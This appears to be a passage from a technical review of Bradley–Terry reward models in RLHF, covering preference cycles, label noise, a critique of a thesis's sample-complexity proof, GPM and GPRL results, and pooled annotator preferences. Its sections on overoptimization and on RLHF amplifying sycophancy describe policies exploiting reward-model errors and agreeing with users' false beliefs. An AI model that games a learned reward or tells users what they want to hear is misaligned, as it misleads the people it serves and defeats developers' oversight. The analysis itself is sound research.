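One reason is that the rates in Jahan and colleagues' paper, judging by its examples, seem to be shares of only the triples it classifies as testable. A triple isn't testable if, for example, the judge prefers B to both A and C, because the verdict on A against C then can't complete a cycle. A cyclic triple is always testable, but a transitive one is testable only if the response shared by the first two comparisons ranks in the middle, which happens a third of the time when the order is random. If the published rates are shares of testable triples, a rate t corresponds to t/(3 − 2t) of all triples, and the three rates become 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%. At p = 0.7, the loss for the highest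 rate falls from 2.0 points to about 0.8.

The other reason is that noise creates cycles even when BT is exactly right. Take the earlier triple that fits BT, with preferences of 70%, 70% and 84.5%. If an annotator judges each pair once, the three answers form a cycle with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 ≈ 0.152

15% of triples can be cyclic even without misspecification. Taking the majority of three independent answers per pair lowers this only to about 8%.

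Some evidence suggests that noise produces many of the cycles in AI judges' preferences. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how often ten language models judged sets of five items without producing a cycle. Models with fewer cycles also tended to give the same verdict when sampled repeatedly. When the models compared summaries for coherence, between 82.5% and 96.2% of the sets had no cycle. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered this share for all ten. For Llama-3-8B it fell from 91.0% to 65.0%, while agreement with human judgments hardly changed, from 67.8% to 67.2%. Cycles that reflected stable preferences shouldn't become nearly four times as common when only the prompt changes.

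Liu and colleagues also trained models on cleaned comparisons, which they generated from a single ranking estimated from the noisy labels. They report that these models became more consistent without losing agreement with people, so the cycles in the original labels probably carried little information about human preferences.

### What one label per pair can't show

Most preference datasets have one label for each pair of responses. The label records which response won, but not how often it would win if more people compared the two. A reward model that predicts 70% of these labels correctly may therefore be a poor model, or it may be a perfect model of people who often disagree.

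Jahan and colleagues collected human preferences between answers, scored the answers on nine qualities, such as completeness and coherence, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers' scores. This is in effect a BT reward model with nine features, since each answer's reward is a weighted sum of its own scores. It reached 68.3% accuracy. GPT-4o, which reads both answers together and can produce cyclic preferences, reached 69.4%. The test set had about 1,400 comparisons, too few to detect a one-point difference reliably. With only one label per comparison, we also can't tell whether both methods are close to the highest achievable accuracy or both miss the same things.

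Two labels per pair are enough to put limits on the ceiling. Two independent annotators agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². If their average agreement over all pairs is a, then

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting one annotator's choices is between 75% and about 85%. It is 75% when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 85% when all preferences are equally strong. A reward model that scores 74% could therefore gain between 1 and about 11 points. Collecting more labels per pair narrows this range.

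Repeated labels on unconnected pairs measure only noise, so detecting misspecification takes repeated votes on every pair within a group of responses. Chawla and colleagues collected such votes from language models for all pairs among the 50 items in each task, using four wordings of the question and both orders of the items.

They then measured how much the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, the looser condition that BT implies. For comparison, they simulated choices from models that give each item one score and turn score differences into probabilities with any increasing curve, including BT's. The real choices violated the condition more than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. The excess remained when they held the wording and order fixed, so noise around a single ranking can't explain it.

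This result doesn't directly measure lost accuracy. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C each 70% of the time, and A to C 65% of the time, the choices violate the condition, but the order A, B, C still matches the judge's majority preference on every pair, so the ranking loss is zero.

The violations also appeared on questions with correct answers, such as which of two US cities has more people. Chawla and colleagues needed the equivalent of nearly five separate BT rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's city comparisons. Cities have only one true order by population, so these inconsistencies are mistakes rather than preferences, and some of the cycles in AI judges' verdicts on responses may be mistakes too. The number was 2.6 for human choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas, about which person a runaway car should hit. That figure pools many people, so it doesn't show that any one of them was inconsistent.

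### Gains from bigger models and better data

Other changes to a reward model have much larger effects than the estimated loss from cycles. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Gemma-2B with Llama-3.1-8B as the base of their BT model, its RewardBench average rose by 15.7 points, nearly eight times the estimated ranking loss from 15% cyclic triples at p = 0.7. The two bases differ in developer as well as size, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone.

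Training data matters too, and it accounted for the eight-point spread that Pukdee and colleagues found. On RMB, a harder benchmark, DeepSeek's BT and pair-input models were practically tied. OPRM, which has a different base model and different training data, scored more than 17 points higher than both. OPRM isn't a BT model either, but the near tie between DeepSeek's models makes it unlikely that dropping BT explains OPRM's lead.

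Errors in AI-generated labels can also be much larger than the error from preference cycles. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable, with instructions to leave its content unchanged. The judge's verdict flipped about 35% of the time when it compared the two responses directly and 9% of the time when it scored each one separately.

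A richer preference model wouldn't fix these flips. A judge that gives every assertive response a bonus can follow BT exactly, because the bonus is part of the response's score. BT and GPM would both learn the bias. Developers can reduce it by changing how they collect labels.

Response order also matters. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers in each comparison, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Gemini-2.5 and 1.7 points for Llama-4. Each drop is about as large as the highest estimate of the accuracy lost to cycles.

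In these comparisons, the case for bigger models and better data is clearest when the reward model is still weak. The Llama-based BT model had only 9.4 points of error left on RewardBench. If the preferences in some other test set added 2 points to BT's error, that would be about a fifth of a 9.4-point error. Part of the rest would be label noise, so the 2 points would be a larger share of the removable error.

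### Does misspecification make preferences harder to learn?

Misspecification could also matter by increasing the amount of data that developers need. Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that the increase is drastic.

Guo's claim concerns ranking n items from comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Let Δ be the smallest difference between two items' scores, and let γ be the largest difference between a true preference probability and the best BT fit. If BT is exactly right, the number of comparisons needed grows like n log n / Δ². Guo argues that for any γ above zero, it instead grows like n²/γ², up to logarithmic factors. For 500 items with Δ = 0.008, Guo puts the transition at γ ≈ 0.000016. Human choices surely differ from BT by more than that, so all real preference learning would be in the regime that needs more comparisons.

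The n²/γ² figure is a reasonable number of comparisons for estimating every pair's preference separately. Comparing each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs about log n / γ² times is enough to estimate every preference to within γ, and Guo uses this procedure for the upper bound.

BT training doesn't need to know every pair. With randomly chosen pairs, it ranks responses by their average win rates, and a win rate is just the average of a series of wins and losses. A standard result on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate all n win rates to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

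about n · log(2n/δ) / (4ε²)

The number of comparisons needed to rank n items grows like n log n, and the argument doesn't assume BT is true. For 500 items, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is about 500,000. Estimating all 124,750 pairwise preferences to the same accuracy takes about 385 million. Misspecification changes which ranking BT converges to, but finding that ranking doesn't take many more comparisons.

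Guo's lower bound is meant to show that every method needs on the order of n² comparisons, but both versions of the proof have errors. The version in the main text starts from two neighbouring items in the ranking. Only about 4/n of random comparisons involve either item, and Guo argues that misspecification makes the rest useless for ordering the two. The rest are useless under exact BT as well, since comparing C with D shows nothing about whether A ranks above B. The same argument would therefore give n² when γ = 0, contradicting the n log n result in the same thesis. It overcounts because it ignores that each comparison helps place both of its items relative to all their neighbours.

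The bound's dependence on γ is also wrong. Combining the quantities in the main-text proof gives a bound proportional to n²γ²/Δ², not n²/γ². This bound goes to zero as γ does, so it doesn't show a jump at the smallest deviation from BT.

The longer proof in the appendix uses a different argument to derive a lower bound of log n / (4γ²) on the number of comparisons a learner needs. It then equates this bound with n²/γ² because Δ = 1/n is the usual scaling. But Δ doesn't appear in the bound, so setting it to 1/n changes nothing. For n = 500, the proof gives a bound of about 1.6/γ², while the theorem needs one on the order of 250,000/γ².

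The two versions also differ in what the learner has to recover, which is the order of all neighbouring items in the main text and the single best item in the appendix, in a case where one item beats every other head to head. If BT's best fit puts a different item first, as in the earlier example with a Condorcet winner, BT won't find the right one with any number of comparisons, because the model is misspecified.

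Guo supports the theory with simulations. When γ rose from 0 to 0.01, the number of comparisons needed rose from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 items. At γ = 0.01, the number needed therefore grew roughly as n² between the two sizes. The simulations can't fix the proof, though, and the growth may be due to the chosen form of misspecification or the chosen target.

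Guo's thesis also overestimates how far real annotators depart from BT. Guo converts a published Cohen's kappa (annotator agreement beyond chance) of about 0.65 into a γ of roughly 0.08 to 0.12. But annotators can follow BT exactly and still disagree often. If every pair has a 70% favourite, two such annotators agree 58% of the time. Their kappa is only 0.16 when each label is equally common, even though γ is zero.

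Even a correct version of the theorem would have little bearing on reward models, because it treats each item as having its own score that must be learned from comparisons involving that item. A reward model calculates scores from the text with shared weights, so a comparison between two responses also provides information about others. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 80,000 comparisons. If each response appeared only once, there were 160,000 responses, and n log n would be about 1.9 million. By that standard they had far too little data even if BT were exactly right, yet the Llama-based BT model ranked 90.6% of RewardBench's pairs correctly.

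Item-by-item counts are more relevant to leaderboards, which rank a fixed list of language models and collect many votes on each one.

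## Optimizing hard against a learned reward

The error estimates so far apply to responses like those in the training data, but training shifts the policy towards different responses that the reward model scores highly. An error that affects one response in a hundred before training can affect most responses afterwards. If Bradley–Terry (BT) misspecification causes errors of this kind, it could make the trained policy much worse while only slightly reducing pairwise accuracy.

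Experiments confirm that optimizing hard against a learned reward eventually makes outputs worse. This happens even when one score per response is enough to rank every pair correctly, and policies trained with richer preference models have had mixed results.

### How training multiplies an error

The earlier rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, written with a rescaling factor Z(x), gives the "tilted" policy:

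π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

E[ r ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as exponential tilting and warns that it can amplify errors in a misaligned reward.

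Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model correctly gives 99% of the base policy's responses a score of 0 but mistakenly gives the other 1% a score of 2. After training, the over-scored responses make up this share of outputs:

0.01 · exp(2/β) / ( 0.99 + 0.01 · exp(2/β) )

| β | Factor exp(2/β) | Over-scored share of outputs | KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
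| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 403 | 80% | 3.2 |

The reward model is the same in all three rows. Only the penalty changes.

An error of 2 is plausible for a misspecified BT model. In the earlier cycle where annotators never compared C with A, BT scored A 1.7 above C, while the true log-odds favoured C by 0.85, so the error was about 2.5.

In the example so far, the learned reward rises without any real gain. The example can also show true quality falling if we add another 1% of responses that really are better, with a true value of 1 and a correct score of 1. Their share of outputs rises to 2.5% at β = 1 and 4.6% at β = 0.5, then falls to 3.9% at β = 1/3 and 1.7% at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the over-scored responses make up 95% of outputs, whereas with a correct reward model the better responses would make up 36%. True quality rises and then falls while the learned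 reward keeps rising, which is overoptimization.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In the two-group example, this picks an over-scored response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 15% of the time for n = 16 and 48% of the time for n = 66. (Picking the best of 66 gives about the same KL divergence from the base policy as β = 1/3.) The size of the error doesn't matter once it is large enough to put a response on top, so an error of 0.1 would do as much harm here as an error of 2.

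### Why a low average error is not enough

In the two-group example, the reward model's average error is 0.02 over the base policy's responses. After training at β = 1/3, the average error over the policy's responses is 1.6, because training made the over-scored responses 80 times as common.

Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the ordinary responses to the over-scored ones. The reward model then misranks only the pairs that contain one of each. These make up 2% of random pairs from the base policy but 32% from the trained policy. The highest estimate of the accuracy that BT loses to cycles in the AI-judge data is also about two points.

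BT training gives these errors little weight because pairs with rare responses seldom appear in the training data. A general preference model trained on the same comparisons has equally little data on them, so this problem alone isn't a reason to use a richer model. New comparisons between the current policy's responses would help either kind of model.

Any nonzero average error, however small, can produce a bad policy if it is concentrated on few enough responses. With the average error held at 0.02 and β at 1, if the reward model over-scores 1% of responses by 2, they become 7% of outputs. If it over-scores 0.5% by 4, they become 22%, and if it over-scores 0.25% by 8, they become 88%.

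In general, suppose the reward model over-scores a share p of responses by ε/p, so that its average error is ε, and that these responses are truly worse than the rest by a fixed amount D. Their learned reward exceeds that of the rest by ε/p − D, which grows without limit as p shrinks. The exponential weight on these responses grows much faster than p falls, so for any ε and any β, they get almost all of the policy's probability when p is small enough. The trained policy is then worse than the base policy by almost D. Its regret, the gap between it and the best achievable policy, is therefore large even though the reward model's average error is tiny.

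This argument needs scores that can be arbitrarily wrong. If no error exceeds R, the over-scored responses make up more than half of the outputs only when

β < R / log( (1 − p) / p )

For R = 2, the threshold is about 0.44 when p = 1% and about 0.22 when p = 0.01%. A stronger KL penalty therefore protects against the rarest errors, but developers can't easily check which rare errors remain. A test set of 3,000 random pairs from the base policy would more likely than not contain no examples of an error that occurs in one response in 10,000.

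If the learned reward is within ε of the true one on every response, the policy that is best for the learned reward is at most 2ε worse on the true objective, KL penalty included, than the best policy. This is because switching between the two rewards changes any policy's objective by at most ε. Held-out accuracy can't establish that the error is within ε on every response, because it measures an average.

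Results under mild optimization may not predict what happens under stronger optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward, is higher among responses that show the behaviour than among those that don't. Lowering β strengthens the optimization and gives rare high scores more weight in that average.

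In one of their examples, every response in the first group scores 1, while most responses in the second group score 0 and a few score much higher. If each group starts with half of the outputs and 1% of the second group scores 3, the first group's share rises to 70% at β = 1, then falls to 60% at β = 0.5 and 20% at β = 1/3. A developer who tested only at β = 1 would wrongly expect the first group to still be the larger one at β = 1/3.

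### Overoptimization when one score is enough

Overoptimization can occur even when a single score per response ranks every pair correctly, so it isn't by itself evidence against Bradley–Terry. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) demonstrated it in such a setting, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. In each pair of responses, the one the gold model scored higher won. The researchers generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

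The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the curves were

best of n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), but they warn that its formula doesn't hold near the starting point, where the slope is infinite.

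The gold model can't produce cycles or disagreements between annotators. Its labels are always consistent, whereas BT assumes that the less-preferred response sometimes wins. BT can fit these labels as closely as desired by increasing the score differences, so it isn't misspecified in any way that affects the ranking. The proxies' errors must come from limited data, small networks and poor generalization to the responses that optimization favours.

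Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier without raising the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

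The decline in gold score also rules out the simple explanation that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response whose proxy score is 2 above average has an expected gold score 1 above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but more optimization still helps. As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score requires another kind of error, such as a group of bad responses that the proxy consistently rates too highly.

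Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's win rates in place of a gold score and finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't stop the win rate from declining and may have made the decline worse. DPO relies on BT, so this experiment can't show whether a general preference model would do better.

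The rise and fall therefore appears with or without misspecification. To show that BT makes it worse, researchers would need to compare BT with a general preference model under equal optimization pressure and find that the BT-trained policy peaks lower or declines sooner.

### Policies trained on GPM rewards

In principle, a general preference model has an advantage here because its ranking of responses can change as the policy changes. In the earlier example, most annotators prefer A to B, but BT ranks B first because of its wins against C, and it keeps that ranking even after the policy stops writing C.

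General Preference Optimization (GPO), the training method that Zhang and colleagues introduce, scores each response by its average log-odds of beating the current policy's responses. When the policy produces A, B and C equally often, B scores highest at 0.67, while A scores 0.20. Once C makes up less than about 10% of outputs, A scores highest, and further training favours A, the response that most annotators prefer.

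Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPM produces better policies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with either GPO or self-play preference optimization (SPPO), an earlier method that uses average win probabilities instead of log-odds. GPT-4-turbo then compared each policy's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if the answers had been equally long. The table shows results from the third iteration.

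| Reward model size | Method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SPPO | BT | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| 8B | SPPO | GPM | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
| 8B | GPO | BT | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
| 8B | GPO | GPM | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |
| 2B | SPPO | BT | 40.01 | 42.12 | 2,136 |
| 2B | SPPO | GPM | 36.06 | 45.61 | 2,498 |
| 2B | GPO | BT | 42.21 | 44.20 | 2,151 |
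| 2B | GPO | GPM | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2,582 |

GPM had the higher raw win rate in all four comparisons and in the eight from the earlier iterations, and the paper's claim of improved downstream performance relies on these figures. But GPM's answers were also longer every time, averaging up to 3,249 tokens by the paper's count, and its length-controlled win rate was lower in all four comparisons.

GPM's results also worsened relative to BT's with every iteration in all four combinations. With the 8B reward models and SPPO, GPM led by 1.3 length-controlled points after the first iteration, then trailed by 1.8 after the second and 3.1 after the third. If BT's restriction did more harm as optimization continued, GPM's relative results should have improved.

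Length control might penalize detail that users want, so the adjusted figures could understate GPM's benefit. But optimization could also have made answers longer without making them better, and GPM may have learned a stronger preference for length from the training data than BT did. Either way, the 8B GPM predicted preferences slightly better than BT on RewardBench but didn't produce a clearly better policy.

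### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

GPRL, a newer method, gets much better results from the same kind of reward model. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that a single score lets a policy improve on whichever quality the score is most sensitive to while neglecting the others. GPRL keeps the parts of a GPM's output separate for longer.

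GPRL builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current policy and scores them with a reward model. It then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

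GPRL does this separately for each of the GPM's two-number blocks. Umer and colleagues use three blocks and groups of eight responses. Within each block, they compare every response with the other seven and average the results. They then normalize these averages so that each block has the same spread within the group, and add the three normalized scores. Without normalization, a block with a large spread, perhaps one that tracks length, could determine the total almost alone.

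The sum is still one number per response, so training works as in GRPO, except that the number depends on the rest of the group and can't come from a fixed score. The paper's general formula weights the blocks by prompt, but the main experiments weighted all three equally.

GPRL also has a drift monitor. It tracks how much each block contributes to the total variance of the scores before normalization, and measures the change since the start of training:

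drift = KL( current variance shares ‖ initial variance shares )

If each block starts with one third of the variance, the drift passes the default threshold of 0.2 when one block's share reaches about 65%. The controller then reduces that block's weight from 1 to about 0.62, raises the other two to about 1.19, and multiplies the KL penalty by 1.5. When the drift falls below the threshold again, the weights and the penalty gradually return to their initial values.

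The policy again started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After three epochs, GPRL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 56.51, compared with 41.92 for GRPO with a BT reward model of the same size and training data. GPRL's answers were also shorter, with an average length of 1,600 against 1,893. (Umer and colleagues call the unit tokens, but characters seem more likely, since they capped training responses at 512 tokens.)

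GPRL also did better on three other benchmarks. It scored 8.33 against 7.69 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, 37.98 against 35.41 on WildBench's 100-point scale, and 1.3 against 0.8 on Arena-Hard. If the Arena-Hard scores are percentages of the benchmark's 500 prompts, the difference is two or three wins.

The researchers then changed one part of GPRL at a time. The results below are length-controlled win rates with the 8B GPM after three epochs.

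| Configuration | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method: 3 blocks, 8 responses per group, threshold 0.2 | 56.51 |
| 1 block | 44.21 |
| 2 blocks | 51.86 |
| 4 blocks | 56.18 |
| 6 blocks | 55.74 |
| One normalization for all blocks together | 52.34 |
| No drift controller | 52.84 |
| Drift threshold 0.05 | 52.44 |
| Drift threshold 0.10 | 55.21 |
| Drift threshold 0.40 | 55.62 |
| 2 responses per group | 47.83 |
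| 4 responses per group | 53.62 |
| 16 responses per group | 56.74 |

The number of blocks matters most. Normalizing all blocks together lowered the score by about four points and increased the average answer length to 2,104, which supports the idea that normalizing them separately limits the tendency towards long answers.

The controller's benefit appears late in training. Between the second and fifth epochs, the win rate fell from 55.92 to 47.82 without the controller and rose from 53.96 to 56.47 with it.

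The threshold results are hard to explain, though. The run without a controller ended the third epoch with a drift of only 0.11, so a controller with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.4 should have done little. Yet the runs with those thresholds both scored well above the run without a controller. Either the drift rose above the threshold partway through and fell again, or some of the apparent benefit is variation between runs.

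### What explains GPRL's lead

GPRL leads BT by 14.59 points on AlpacaEval. This is too large to dismiss as noise, because with 805 prompts the standard error of the difference between two win rates is at most about 2.5 points. But the comparison exaggerates GPRL's advantage, and cycles probably don't explain the lead.

Umer and colleagues report BT's score after its performance had already declined. They say the run peaked before the third epoch but don't report the peak. Their appendix also gives the BT run's score as 43.18, while the main results give 41.92, and they don't explain the difference. Still, BT would have had to fall 14.6 points from its peak for that peak to match GPRL's third-epoch score. GPRL without its controller lost 8.1 points between the second and fifth epochs, so a 14.6-point fall in less time is unlikely. The missing peak probably explains a few points of the gap.

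The BT run also had no equivalent of the controller, which can raise the KL penalty when drift is high. Developers can stop a BT run at its best checkpoint or raise its KL penalty during training, and a fair baseline would do at least one of these.

Length adjustment accounts for nearly half of GPRL's lead over BT. The lead is 14.6 points with the adjustment and 7.8 without it, from raw win rates of 48.33 and 40.51. GPT-4-turbo is both the judge and the reference model for all of these figures, and the paper has no human ratings.

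The head-to-head comparison uses only one base policy. Umer and colleagues tried GPRL on three others, but without a matching BT run. On one of these, Gemma-2-9B, GPRL reached 74.31, compared with the 72.4 they cite for SimPO, a variant of DPO that trains without a reference model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL led SimPO by almost 12 points, so its advantage over other methods seems to depend heavily on the base policy.

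The one-block result is the best evidence on whether cycles matter. A single GPM block can represent cycles, as the earlier example of three evenly spaced vectors showed, although Umer and colleagues describe the one-block run as GRPO with a BT-style score. That run scored only 44.21, within about 2.3 points of BT.

Adding blocks raised the score by 12.3 points, so most of GPRL's gain seems to come from combining several separately normalized scores. (Some of this comes from the controller. With one block, that block always has 100% of the variance, so the drift is always zero. Three blocks without the controller beat one block by 8.6 points.)

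Several transitive scores might work just as well. Developers could train separate BT reward models for helpfulness, accuracy and style, normalize each model's scores within the group, add them up and monitor their variances. Umer and colleagues did not test this alternative. They prove that GPRL gives a response a lower total if its losses on other blocks outweigh its gain on one, but any weighted sum has this property, including a sum of BT scores.

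It is also unclear what the blocks represent. The paper describes them as roughly corresponding to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. But when all blocks have equal weight, a rotation can mix them together, changing the scores within each block while leaving every predicted preference the same. Two GPMs that make identical predictions could therefore give the policy different advantages. The preference data alone don't determine which qualities end up in which block, so GPRL's success may depend on how the GPM happened to train.

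### When BT reverses the direction of a bias

The case for GPRL doesn't depend on BT being misspecified, but misspecification can change the direction of training. Shapira and colleagues construct an example involving sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. A prompt contains such a belief and has four possible responses. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The base policy produces a, b, c and d 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively.

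The table shows the preferences they chose and the predictions that follow from their best BT fit.

| Comparison | Annotators' preference | BT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| b over d | 98.0% | 57.6% |
| d over c | 94.4% | 39.5% |
| c over b | 64.4% | 53.0% |
| d over a | 87.4% | 49.8% |
| c over a | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| b over a | 50.9% | 57.4% |

The first three rows form a strong cycle, which BT can't represent. To measure annotators' bias towards agreement, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, weighting each response by how often the base policy writes it. The result is +0.316, which favours agreement. If BT were correct, its learned scores for agreeing responses would average 0.316 higher than those for correcting ones. Instead, they average 0.066 lower.

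The reversal happens because BT fits win rates rather than average log-odds. The positive average comes mostly from b's 98% win rate against d (log-odds of 3.9), but the agreeing responses beat the correcting ones only 48% of the time. BT therefore scores the correcting responses higher, which discourages sycophancy in this case. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether developers care about how often a response wins or how decisively it wins.

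With these BT scores, the agreeing responses fall from 60% of outputs to 58% at β = 1 and, under stronger optimization, to 33% at β = 0.1, as c takes over. Annotators prefer d to c 94% of the time, but training has almost eliminated d. Training with a general preference model wouldn't settle on one response, because the model would favour d once c became common, then b once d became common.

This example proves that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. It needs near-unanimous preferences that contradict one another. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the direction can't reverse if the average log-odds bias exceeds

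(average BT error) / ( δ · (1 − δ) )

where the average error is over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and all true and predicted preferences for those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 20% and 80% and BT misses them by three percentage points on average, a bias of 0.19 is enough. This is the log-odds of a 55% preference. In their constructed example, the average error is about 17 points and the preferences are much more extreme, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

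They also measured how public reward models score sycophantic responses. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the sample size on these prompts and decreased on the others.

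The researchers used different system prompts to get the two kinds of responses, so some of the gap may reflect style rather than agreement. The measurements also don't test whether BT is misspecified, because BT and GPM would both learn a preference for agreement, just as both would learn a bonus for assertive answers.

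## Pooling labels from people who disagree

A reward model usually learns from labels pooled across many annotators, with no information about who gave which label. If annotators differ in lasting ways, one score has to represent several populations. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry (BT) model can't in general represent a mixture of BT models. The earlier example with two groups of annotators illustrated this.

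A developer can deal with this kind of misspecification differently from cycles in one person's preferences. If the developer can tell the groups apart, BT may fit each of them well.

### How consistent people give inconsistent totals

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B and choose it 60% of the time. The other 40% prefer B and choose it 95% of the time. The share of labels that favour A is

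0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38

So 62% of the labels favour B, although most people prefer A. A reward model trained on these labels scores B about 0.49 above A.

BT isn't misspecified here. With only two responses, it can match any preference rate by adjusting the difference in their scores, and a general preference model would also predict 62%. Favouring B may be a reasonable compromise, because the minority chooses much more decisively. But a developer who reads the pooled label as a majority vote would be wrong about what most people want, and more labels from the same mix of people wouldn't correct the mistake.

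Three responses are enough for pooling to create a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses as follows:

- group 1: A, then B, then C
- group 2: B, then C, then A
- group 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If everyone always follows their own ranking, each of these preferences has a pooled rate of 2/3. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory.

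Adding BT noise weakens the cycle but doesn't remove it. Let each annotator give their favourite a score of 2, their second choice 0 and their last choice −2. Groups 1 and 3 then choose A over B 88% of the time, and group 2 does so 2% of the time. The pooled rate is 59%, and by symmetry it is the same for B over C and C over A. For any positive gap s between neighbouring scores, the pooled rate is

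1/2 + t³ / ( 3(1 + t²) ), where t = tanh(s/2)

This is always above one half, so the cycle appears no matter how noisy the individual choices are. BT can only give the three responses equal scores.

### How often majorities form cycles

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can give the higher reward to the majority's preferred response in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Matching the majority's choice is a much weaker condition than BT, because the reward doesn't have to match the size of the majority. They also prove that any longer cycle implies a cycle among three responses, so checking triples is enough.

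For three responses, they drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random and found a cycle about 6% of the time. For n responses and at least three labellers, they prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They prove this under two assumptions about how labellers get their rankings. Under "impartial culture", each labeller independently draws one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. Under the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

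Cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If three labellers each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations (5.6%) give a cycle. If n responses are split into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability that no group has one is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of at least one cycle is therefore over 43% with 30 responses and over 99% with 300.

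But the share of triples that are cyclic stays at 5.6%. For three responses, each majority in such a cycle is two to one, so by the earlier formula using a single ranking lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points on average. Hundreds of responses will almost certainly contain at least one cycle, but the resulting loss isn't necessarily large.

The theorem also doesn't show that BT is misspecified. In a population that follows the Luce model, the share of people who prefer response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the BT formula with a score of log λᵢ, so the population as a whole fits BT exactly. The cycles come from majority votes in a panel of fixed size. For a given set of responses with different weights, cycles become rarer as the panel grows.

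Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. Their theorem supports this when the developer wants to match the exact majorities of a small panel. A reward model trained on labels from many people instead estimates preference rates in the population, where cycles arise only from lasting differences in taste, like those among the three groups. The 6% figure describes populations, but it assumes that every mix of the six rankings is equally likely.

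### What a pooled score represents

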